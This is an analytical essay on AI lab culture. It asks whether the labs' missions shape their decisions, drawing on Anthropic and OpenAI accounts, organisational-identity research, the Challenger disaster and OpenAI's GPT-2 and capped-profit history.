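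A pledge is harder to fake because keeping it costs money. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that by the time of the listing, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price. An employee with that stake who kept a pledge like Vendrov's would give away about $27 million. But an employee who plans to spend the money on malaria nets or AI safety research still has a reason, though an unselfish one, to want the shares to rise.

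Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people have joined his company because of some responsible practice, which he calls "X". When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates do this. Fore quotes a blunter version from 2024, in which the recruit sends the rival a written list of reasons, and after five such lists the rival "gets really sick of it".

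Amodei presents this as part of the race to the top, but the claim is hard to check without knowing what X was and which company copied it. The request probably affects the recruits too. After telling a rejected employer in writing that Anthropic is more responsible, a recruit would find it awkward to abandon that position a month later.

### Inside the company

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture was good. Every two weeks he brings a three- or four-page document to a meeting of the whole company, talks for an hour about its models, its products, the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. Staff call these talks Dario Vision Quests, a name he resisted because it suggested he was smoking peyote. He also writes a great deal on the company's Slack, often in reply to worries staff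 have raised in internal surveys.

The Washington Post describes Amodei as leading through essays too, but he told Patel that he wouldn't say he wrote essays internally. They may only disagree about whether a long Slack post counts as an essay. The 40% figure is his own estimate, and one that makes a chief executive look good, but his critics and admirers agree that the talks happen and matter.

Amodei says he is "entirely unfiltered" with staff and avoids the defensive language companies use in public. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* compares this with the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, whose critics say so much bluntness can make employees more guarded. But employees who hear their chief executive admit to problems also have more reason to believe him when he says the mission is sincere.

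According to the Post, Amodei's talks and writing have made certain beliefs seem obvious to people inside Anthropic, such as that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Schein would have called these basic assumptions, which members no longer debate. A lunch conversation that Vendrov describes suggests how this can happen without anyone forbidding debate. Somebody said that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

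He found Anthropic's leaders very responsive to criticism, but he couldn't win any of the arguments and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. Amodei described much the same thing as a leader, telling Patel that everyone agreed on the mission and debated how best to accomplish it. Such a company can look much more open to someone arguing about methods than to someone who doubts the purpose.

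Vendrov mostly encountered the argument for taking part as a justification for dull work. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic could deploy AI for good, but found that it was pursuing uses like automated customer support. Revenue from these would help the company raise money for larger models and more research. An employee who accepts this reasoning can see nearly any profitable task as a contribution to safety. When Vendrov complained that he wasn't working on what he believed in, his manager told him to work longer hours so that he could do both.

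Some of the teaching was less deliberate. After the company surprised staff with an all-you-can-eat sushi evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would rather they served rice and beans. Bent, looking back on his first year at Anthropic, fondly remembered a colleague who used to arrange a one-to-one meeting with every new hire. He also wrote that being "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything, is a skill people can improve. People usually describe a belief as a skill only where their colleagues value it.

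Anthropic's staff joke about the company's culture, as Kunda's engineers did about theirs. The Post saw a text message in which a hiring manager told a candidate, who did not get the job, that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. People also joke this way about employers they believe in, so the message is not necessarily a confession.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs

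OpenAI seems to leave more to chance. Calvin French-Owen worked there from May 2024 until the summer of 2025 and published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks after leaving. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. People started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around whatever looked promising. He saw three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the company settled on one. Van Maanen and Schein would have expected newcomers who learned this way to reshape their jobs rather than accept them, and French-Owen describes newcomers doing so.

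OpenAI's staff had different ideas of what the company was. French-Owen compares the company to a group of scientists at Los Alamos who accidentally created a hugely popular consumer product and then wanted to sell to governments and businesses. He thought people who had been there longer were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a nonprofit for good. After one year, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, so most of them had never known OpenAI as only a research lab.

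French-Owen may have picked up some of OpenAI's view of itself while working there. He had joined to learn how people train models, work with talented colleagues and launch a great product, none of which required believing in a mission. By the end he was praising OpenAI for distributing the benefits of AI, because anyone could use ChatGPT without logging in. This is close to what Altman says about sharing AGI widely, but French-Owen may have seen the company this way only because he likes launching products.

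Outsiders know less about how Google DeepMind introduces new staff to its beliefs. Its recruits also join Google, which has much older habits and its own ways of hiring and promoting people, so the lab controls less of what newcomers learn than Anthropic does. The merger with Google Brain added many researchers who already had Brain's habits. If Google DeepMind has a shared belief about its purpose, that belief probably comes more from attracting people who want to do science than from anything like Amodei's talks. This is a guess based on whom the lab hires and what its leaders celebrate.

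Several Chinese labs appear to build strong models without asking their researchers to believe much about the lab. The American researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited many of them in spring 2026, reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large share of the people building the models were still students. Interconnected (2026), written by someone who travelled with him, adds that the students' internships last one or two years and that the labs give them the same access to data and computing power as full-time staff. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships.

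When Lambert asked these researchers about the social risks of AI or how models should behave, far fewer than in America had developed views or wanted to influence these matters. They saw their role as building the best model. He first attributed this to humility, then corrected the article to say that they had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage people to debate how society should be organised. If he is right, much of the selection happened before they had any contact with a lab.

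Lambert may also have seen only what his hosts were willing to show him. In a comment on the article, an employee of one of the labs wrote that rivalry between Chinese labs was real and that people may have hidden it from a guest. But the employee agreed that an engineering mindset often overwhelmed broader moral and political thinking, and considered this a weakness. Lambert thanked seven labs by name, and DeepSeek, whose founder talks most about curiosity and culture, was not among them.

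### How far to trust people who leave

If Schneider is right that people who don't fit tend to leave, former employees' accounts of a lab will be unusually critical and current employees' accounts unusually loyal. Current employees also have reasons to hold back criticism, since they own shares in the lab and answer to its managers. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Former employees have reasons to hold back too. French-Owen wrote that he might well return to OpenAI, and Vendrov's confidentiality agreements influenced which memories he chose to share.

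Anonymous sources are harder to assess because readers can't tell how senior they were or whether they left with a grievance. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including several current and former employees, so it is unlikely to be wrong about practices that hundreds of people have seen, such as the talks and the interviews. It is less reliable on what staff privately believe. One person who left in 2026 told the Post that people at Anthropic thought they would "put on our capes", be the responsible ones and gain great power, and that their responsibility made it right to gain more. This closely resembles the worry that the argument for taking part can justify almost any expansion, but it is one person's account of what others thought.

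An outside reporter's impressions broadly fit Vendrov's memories. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted that July, Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that dread was a dominant theme of his conversations at Anthropic, though not all of them were about existential risk. He compared himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant where the kitchen staff only wanted to talk about food poisoning. Roose visited within months of the lunch Vendrov describes. Roose's sources knew they were talking to a journalist, while Vendrov's colleagues were talking to a coworker, so the dread was probably more than a performance for the press.

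### Growth, wealth and offers from rivals

About forty people worked at Anthropic when Vendrov joined, few enough that a co-founder could persuade a hesitant candidate in person. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, the company grew by an average of about 200 people a month, or ten every working day. At that rate, Bent's colleague would have needed five hours a day to give each new hire a half-hour meeting. Amodei told Patel that he wrote and gave talks because he couldn't reach 2,500 people one by one. Seven months later, the company had twice as many employees, by the higher of the published counts.

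The talks can still reach everyone, but they can't replace colleagues who know how things are done. Many newcomers must be learning Anthropic's habits from people who are fairly new themselves. Selection has also become harder because the AI safety community is too small to have supplied thousands of recruits. The company has to judge candidates from outside that community by what they say in interviews.

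When Nolan asked Anthropic about the strain on its culture, the company said it remained true to its vision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with hiring and working to establish a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks it is still inadequate. He is judging mainly from outside, and a culture could weaken for some time before outsiders saw the effects.

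Money changes whom a lab attracts. Fore reports an estimate that the listing left 598 employees, not counting the founders, with more than $100 million each. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a source who said that Amodei had expressed concern about new staff coming for the money rather than the mission. Schneider's theory would predict this, since a company that can make its employees this rich will attract people who want to be rich, however it describes its mission to applicants.

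Researchers also move between labs often. In the summer of 2026 Google lost two of its most prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI. Even Safe Superintelligence, which is focused on a single goal, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Axios reports that researchers care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical ideas, as well as money and ideology.

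Staff moving between labs could make the labs more alike or less. People bring habits with them, and French-Owen saw so many engineers arrive from Meta that parts of OpenAI's infrastructure came to resemble Meta's, including a rebuilt version of one of Meta's data systems. But if the people who worry most about safety keep moving to the lab with the strongest reputation for it, that lab will become more committed to safety and the others less so, even if no lab changes anyone's mind. Amodei's story about candidates who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices describes this kind of sorting.

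The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses career data. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures are only a rough guide, because Anthropic's covers people hired while it was small, and its lead over Google DeepMind is too narrow to mean much. Business Insider also reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses of up to a year to stop some British staff from joining rivals, which could keep people in their jobs whether or not they believed in the lab.

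A rising share price has a similar effect, since employees who expect their shares to be worth far more next year have a good reason to stay. Anthropic's high retention before the listing is therefore weak evidence of conviction. Retention will be better evidence once employees are free to sell, because many will then be able to afford to leave. Even then, some will no doubt stay because the work is interesting, or because they like being at the centre of things, as Vendrov did when a co-founder told him who was listening in Washington.

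## Does self-conception drive strategy in other organisations?

All of a lab's employees could believe in its mission without the mission changing any of the lab's decisions. To find out whether a belief matters, we need to know what evidence we would expect to see for each role it might play.

| Evidence | If the belief is a driver | If it is a limit | If it is a justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
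| Private records from before the decision | Leaders give the belief as a reason while they are still choosing | Some obvious options never come up, or leaders dismiss them at once | Leaders discuss money, rivals or legal risk |
| Costs | Leaders knowingly give up revenue, speed or power | The lab forgoes gains that nobody has added up | The lab gives up little or nothing |
| Options considered | The usual ones, with the belief deciding between them | Fewer than a similar company would consider | The usual ones |
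| When the reason first appears | Before the decision | Perhaps never | When someone drafts the announcement, or later |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. People who expect a lawsuit write emails with a judge in mind, and people who all share a belief may not mention it. A lab may accept a loss this year because it expects the resulting reputation to increase profits next year. Options that a company never considered are the hardest to spot, and the best way to find them is to look at a similar company that did consider them.

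Decisions that look principled may also have more ordinary causes. A lab that wants revenue will be careful where customers pay for reliability and less careful elsewhere. One that depends on investors will tend to change its structure or promises around the time it raises money. If a lab is responding to competitors, its releases will come soon after theirs. Leaders also have a reason to do what researchers want when researchers are scarce. Google's 2018 weapons policy, which followed staff protests, could reflect either principle or fear of resignations. If the law is the cause, several labs will change their rules at about the same time, shortly before a statute takes effect.

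If self-conception matters, labs that see themselves differently should respond differently to the same pressures, each in line with what its leaders said beforehand. But self-conception and outside pressure can also work together. Leaders whose staff would resign if the lab abandoned its mission have to keep pursuing it, even if they no longer believe in it themselves. The immediate cause would be the market for talent, but the leaders would not face that pressure if the staff didn't believe in the mission.

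### How much one decision should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change our minds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (likelihood of the evidence if the belief drives decisions ÷ its likelihood if the belief doesn't)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start with even odds that a lab's belief drives its decisions about whom to sell to. A customer then offers the lab a large contract that conflicts with the belief. The lab has a 60% chance of refusing if the belief drives such decisions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't, since it might refuse for another reason, such as doubts about whether the customer will pay. A refusal is therefore three times as likely if the belief drives these decisions, so seeing one raises the odds that it does from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% probability.

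A public statement of values is weak evidence that the stated belief drives decisions, because nearly every company publishes one. If a company has a 95% chance of publishing a statement when the belief drives its decisions and a 90% chance when it doesn't, reading the statement raises a 50% estimate that the belief drives decisions to only about 51%.

| What we observe | Likelihood if the belief drives decisions | Likelihood if it doesn't | Our estimate afterwards |
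| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab refuses the contract | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| The lab accepts the contract | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| The lab refuses, and refusing also attracts recruits | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The lab publishes its values | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The second row is easy to forget, but if a refusal is evidence for the belief, an acceptance must be evidence against it. If a lab refuses one such contract and accepts another, and the two decisions are independent, the probability ends up at 60%. Admirers who list only the refusals and critics who list only the acceptances will both be too confident.

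More statements from the same company don't help much either. Ten independent statements would raise the estimate to 63%, but a company's statements are far from independent. The same few people write them for the same reasons, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

The starting point matters too. A sceptic who saw a 20% chance that the lab held the belief would move only to 43% after the refusal. The hardest number to estimate is how often a company without the belief would turn down the same contract. We rarely know this, so people who agree about what a lab did can still disagree about what it shows.

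### When identity narrows the choices

In the 1980s the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a large bus terminal in Manhattan, had to decide what to do about homeless people in its buildings. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich studied its response in a 1991 article that became one of the best-known works on organisational identity. According to the summary in Oklahoma State University's *Real World Case Study*, the managers and employees they interviewed most often described the Port Authority as an organisation of technical experts, not a social services agency. They also considered it ethical, committed to the region and good at fixing things.

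In 1982 cheap hotels were closing, which put hundreds of men on the street, and more of them were coming to the bus terminal that the Port Authority had just renovated. The Port Authority treated this as a police matter and evicted people under an anti-loitering law. By 1985 homeless people were also at its airports and the World Trade Center, and the bus terminal's managers were looking for social services agencies that would take them. In 1987 New York City repealed the law, crack cocaine made homelessness worse, and the police union, during a contract dispute, gave the press damaging stories about the Port Authority. The Port Authority set up a central team and paid for two drop-in centres, which it wanted the city authorities to run. When they balked, its staff resigned themselves to doing the work and began to feel rather heroic about it. By 1989 they saw the Port Authority as a "quiet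 advocate" for the homeless.

For most of those years, the belief that the Port Authority was not a social services agency seems to have limited what it was willing to do. Its managers turned to the police, then to other agencies, then to the city, and accepted the work only when nobody else would do it.

It is less clear that identity caused the change of policy in 1987. The repeal took away the main legal means of evicting people, and bad press would have worried almost any public body. Dutton and Dukerich argued that staff care how outsiders see their organisation because they judge themselves partly by its reputation. That would have made the criticism especially painful for people who thought of the Port Authority as ethical. This is plausible, but they did not compare the Port Authority with a transport agency that had a different self-image.

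The staff also held so many beliefs about the Port Authority that almost any policy would have fitted at least one of them. "We are not social workers" explains why it kept its distance from the problem, and "we fix things" explains why it later took the problem on. Because the beliefs fit both choices equally well, nobody could have used them to predict which one it would make. The same difficulty arises with a lab that sees itself as both the most careful developer and a leader at the frontier, since a delay fits the first belief and a launch fits the second.

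*Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (Tripsas, 2009) studied a company over its entire life. Tripsas had worked with the company for ten years, according to strategy+business' *The Role of Identity in Organizational Evolution*. The company saw itself as a digital photography business and nearly missed the chance to expand into the broader market for digital storage.

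Tripsas gives two reasons why the company's identity got in the way. First, members noticed and interpreted events according to what they thought the company was, so they could overlook an opportunity that didn't fit. Second, the identity had become part of the company's routines and of what outsiders expected from it, so its leaders could not change it just by deciding to. She calls a technology that conflicts with these expectations "identity-challenging". The first reason is the purest example of identity as a limit, because people never properly see the option and so never decide whether to reject it.

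The study covered ten years, long enough to observe what people believed before anyone knew the outcome, so it is better evidence than most business histories. But Tripsas defines identity to include what outsiders think is core to the company. If customers or investors insisted on photography, the obstacle was partly commercial. The company also eventually moved into digital storage, before a much larger competitor bought it, so its identity seems to have delayed the move but not prevented it.

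Kodak is the more famous example, and a warning about hindsight. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, and in the mid-2000s the company was a leading seller of digital cameras in the United States. So the simplest version of the usual story, that Kodak failed because it was too attached to film to take digital photography seriously, can't be right. Vinokurova (2023) notes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* that business writers and scholars have tended to tell this story, blaming inertia in a company that underestimated how likely the technology was to change. When a company fails, people look for a belief that would explain the failure and can usually find one, but if Kodak had succeeded, the same people might have praised its devotion to photography.

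### Challenger and the slow acceptance of danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold weather could affect the seals. A presidential commission described managers who were under pressure to keep to a schedule, and who apparently broke NASA's own rules and knowingly took a chance.

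The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this when she began her research, and chose the case because she was looking for an example of misconduct. Vaughan (2004), *Theorizing disaster*, describes how the evidence changed her mind. She picked the three most controversial of the alleged rule violations and found that in each case people had done what NASA's rules required. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it before every flight. The commission took this to mean that he had ignored the constraint. But at NASA a waiver was a signed document showing that engineers had done an extra review and approved an exception.

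Vaughan then reconstructed almost a decade of decisions about the boosters, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with the people involved. She found the same sequence again and again. Engineers discovered damage to the O-rings after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later somewhat more damage. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced many of the earlier risk assessments.

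Money was part of the cause, but it affected decisions through NASA's culture. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budgets, and its leaders sped up the launch schedule to keep the funding they had. Managers and engineers came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. One manager, who needed no order to put money before safety, told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster without a working parachute sank and was expensive to lose.

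NASA's launch review process also hid the problem. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a whole day, with thick packets of charts. By the time their conclusions reached top managers, they filled only two pages, took ten minutes to present, and no longer included the doubts. The managers knew about the damage but had little reason to think it was serious.

NASA had postponed Challenger's launch three times and the previous shuttle's launch seven times, so it wasn't simply reckless. Its staff could sincerely see themselves as careful, and follow careful procedures, while accepting a little more danger each year. A frontier lab could do the same if each release without a disaster made the next one seem safer. This is a reason to doubt that sincerely believing in one's own caution gives much protection, even when written rules support that belief.

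Vaughan's work also shows how private records can mislead. In 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, wrote a memo warning of "catastrophe", which sounded damning after the accident. But catastrophe was an official category for the effects of a failure, and NASA had given the same label to more than 700 other shuttle parts. When something really worried people at NASA, they said it might lead to "a bad day". The commission had three months and found documents partly by searching for key words. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. A lawyer who searches a lab's messages for alarming words could make the same mistakes.

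Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of this persuasive, but objected that people can follow every rule and still do wrong. He also thought Vaughan had seen too little of what happened at Thiokol, where managers excluded the engineers from the final decision. The engineers may have been more worried beforehand than the documents suggest. It was extremely unusual for them to advise against a launch without firm data to support their advice, and they did so only after NASA asked.

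Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Boisjoly complained that she made them sound like puppets, but the others corrected only minor facts. Their corrections suggest that she got the details mostly right, but her account cleared many of them of misconduct, so they had an obvious reason to like it.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the official accident report echoed Vaughan's findings, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The report did not independently confirm them, because Vaughan had worked for the investigators and written one of its chapters, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. But the second loss does suggest that removing a few bad managers would not have been enough.

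### Stated values inside technology companies

Technology companies began hiring people to look after ethics in the late 2010s. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed some of them for *Owning Ethics* and called them "ethics owners", because in corporate language the person responsible for a project owns it. The researchers found that the commitment to ethics risked "being absorbed" into three older commitments of the industry. The first was meritocracy, the idea that talented people rise to the top and can be trusted to work out what is right. The second was technological solutionism, the belief that better technology can fix most problems, including those technology has caused. The third was market fundamentalism, which in practice means that a company does only as much about ethics as the market will reward.

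If they are right, stated values can fail without anyone rejecting them. Staff can replace the question of whether to build something with the question of which tool to use, and believe they have dealt with the first. Moss and Metcalf's *Ethics Owners* traces the difficulty to a mismatch, in which the industry is good at solutions that work everywhere but the harms depend on the situation.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and events. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the teams had launch dates to meet, and ethics staff generally had no authority to delay a launch. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

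Performance measures made this worse. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and people who wanted to slow something down had to prove that the delay was worthwhile. One intern's job was to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by allowing harmful activity than by restricting it. He never saw anyone find strong enough evidence. Companies also reorganised constantly, giving the same intern three bosses in three months, and this broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

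Some ethics staff adapted by avoiding the subject. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This probably got more done, but only where the ethical choice also improved the product. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that problems rarely came up because the company was well managed.

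Ali and colleagues explain all this as decoupling, sociologists' term for a gap between an organisation's official policy and what it does. Either people don't follow the policy, or they follow it but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Ali and colleagues expect the second form to be common in AI ethics, where results are hard to measure and the public would notice if a company plainly ignored its policy. A company can then employ sincere ethics staff, run reviews and publish tools without much effect on its products.

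A study in Britain reached much more positive conclusions. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (2025), Maile, Brooks and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of five technology companies between June 2021 and March 2022. Most knew their company's values well, thought their own values matched them, and said the company's values guided their behaviour. One said the company had a kind of "antibodies" against newcomers with big egos. Only two took a clearly different view. A recent graduate called the values "corporate garb", and the founder of one of the companies also considered them rather corporate.

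The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies were about different values. The main values in the British study were teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting customers first. Living up to these usually makes a company more money, so they seldom conflict with profit, whereas fairness reviews can delay a launch. Even sincere belief in teamwork is therefore little help in judging whether beliefs drive decisions, because acting on it seldom means giving up profit.

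The two teams also asked different people different questions. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in barriers to ethics work, and most participants had jobs that involved overcoming those barriers. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually free to complain because they had left. Maile and colleagues found participants through contacts at each company and asked about character strengths and values, which invites people to praise themselves and their employer. They concede that this may have biased the answers, though they had promised participants anonymity.

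The difference in jobs also matters, because someone in sales or engineering may go for years without seeing a company's values conflict with its interests, while an ethics specialist regularly sees such conflicts. This makes the evidence from Ali and colleagues' participants more useful for judging whether a lab would delay a model. But both studies relied mainly on interviews, and neither followed a particular decision from beginning to end, as Vaughan did.

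Safety at an AI lab probably falls somewhere between teamwork and fairness reviews. Customers want models that are reliable and don't leak their data, so a lab can profit from a good deal of safety work. Customers have much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or for a three-month delay while researchers work out what a strange result means. Any influence of a lab's values would have to show up in its decisions about this second kind of work.

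### Why organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field are so similar when their members so often insist that they are different. They argued that once a field is established, its organisations come under pressures that make them more alike, whether or not this makes them more efficient.

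They described three such pressures. The first is coercive and comes from governments or from other organisations that a company depends on. The second is imitation of organisations that look successful, which happens when people don't know how to reach a goal or aren't sure what the goal is. The third comes from the professions, where people who have the same training, read the same work and move between the same employers tend to see the same options as reasonable.

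AI labs meet almost every condition under which DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become alike. They depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Their goal, AGI, has no agreed definition, and nobody knows how to make it safe. They hire many of the same researchers, often from one another. DiMaggio and Powell would therefore have expected the labs to end up with similar safety frameworks even if their leaders believed quite different things, and several of the frameworks did become similar within months.

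NASA is an example of the professional pressure. Vaughan found that its managers and engineers mostly agreed, although she had expected managers to care about the schedule and engineers about safety. A NASA manager explained to her that they were all engineers by training. They had learned from their profession to expect tight budgets and compromises before they worked on a shuttle. Researchers who move between AI labs may likewise bring the same idea of an acceptable risk with them, however different the labs say they are.

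This theory explains similarity much better than difference. If one lab accepts a government contract and another refuses it under the same law and with the same investors watching, pressure towards similarity can't be the reason. The theory may also explain official rules better than what people do with them, since two labs could copy the same framework and one could ignore it. And a belief that the whole field shares, such as the inevitability of powerful AI, could help make labs alike. Similar behaviour is therefore evidence against the influence of beliefs that make each lab feel special, but not against the influence of beliefs they share.

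Imitation can also spread safety measures that don't work. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed disasters including Challenger and Chernobyl, and warned that AI developers have not learned from them. They argue that no particular technical fix or isolated practice can make AI safe, because safety depends on how people, incentives, organisations and technology work together, and requires continual effort.

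Boeing's 737 MAX is one of their examples. Boeing had a long engineering tradition and plenty of procedures, but under business pressure it played down the safety work that a new flight-control system needed. It told regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. That success did not make the system safe in the airliner, where it differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. The 737 MAX suffered two fatal crashes.

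Kroll and colleagues recommend practical steps such as giving safety staff senior positions, rewarding relentless critics, and examining near misses honestly. These seem sensible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from failures. Constant hurry and weak controls preceded many disasters, and they were probably also present at many organisations that never had one. Without comparing the two groups, we can't tell how much a lab would reduce its risk by slowing down or promoting its most persistent critic.

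## Did OpenAI's sense of mission shape its governance and releases?

Outsiders can read what OpenAI's founders wrote before several of the company's biggest decisions, because Elon Musk sued the company in 2024 and his lawyers obtained emails and a diary. More evidence came out when former executives and directors testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Both sides picked the passages that suited them, and some witnesses had interests of their own. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had co-founded a competing start-up. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

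### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. MIT Technology Review noted that the version OpenAI published was only 8% of the full size. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied the risks. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had already released larger models by then.

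OpenAI's leaders discussed withholding dangerous work years before they decided to withhold the full version of GPT-2. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages, Sam Altman proposed in November 2015 that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and it quoted this prediction when it announced GPT-2.

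Warning that a model is too dangerous to release is also good publicity, and OpenAI ended its announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. It was also looking for money, and three weeks later Altman told Musk he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. But OpenAI probably wasn't protecting a trade secret, since it gave the full model away in November, a few months after Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because OpenAI got the attention whatever it did afterwards.

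The mission probably did drive the decision to delay, but the delay cost OpenAI little or no revenue because it had no product based on GPT-2. Groups without OpenAI's Charter made similar choices. In its six-month review, OpenAI noted that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the large versions of a similar model. They may have been following OpenAI's example, but they could do that without believing they had a special duty to humanity.

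It is also unclear how widely OpenAI's staff shared this caution. The announcement's signers included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all left to found Anthropic. OpenAI's management didn't tell the board before launching ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

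### From nonprofit to capped profit

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into OpenAI LP, a new company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they invested, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that OpenAI's obligation to its Charter came first, even if they lost money.

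The founders' emails leave little doubt that they wanted more computing power than they thought donations could buy. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that building AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Within days Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018. Musk favoured this too, but the talks failed that September because he wanted to control the company.

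The following January, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant trying their best to remain a nonprofit. He may well have meant this, but he was also describing nonprofit status as an advantage over competitors. He added that some people were willing to donate to OpenAI and that many more wanted to invest. In December, Musk, who had left the board, told the others that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI announced the new company less than three months later.

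Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days before OpenAI published it. In the draft, OpenAI admitted that it had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and said its leaders had considered an ordinary for-profit company but "were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". In the published version, OpenAI said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. The draft is more useful evidence because it gives the option they rejected and their reason. It was still written for publication, though, and Altman was sending it to a critic.

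Brockman's diary is the most quoted evidence from this period. In November 2017, while Musk was pressing him and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He thought they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed it three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

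Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a confession. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and argued that Brockman was explaining why he should not accept Musk's terms, which he never accepted. The extracts support OpenAI on this point, since someone planning to deceive Musk would have had no reason to avoid making the promise. But they also show that Brockman and Sutskever would have preferred a for-profit company before they knew whether the nonprofit could raise enough money. In a joint email that September, the two had admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion.

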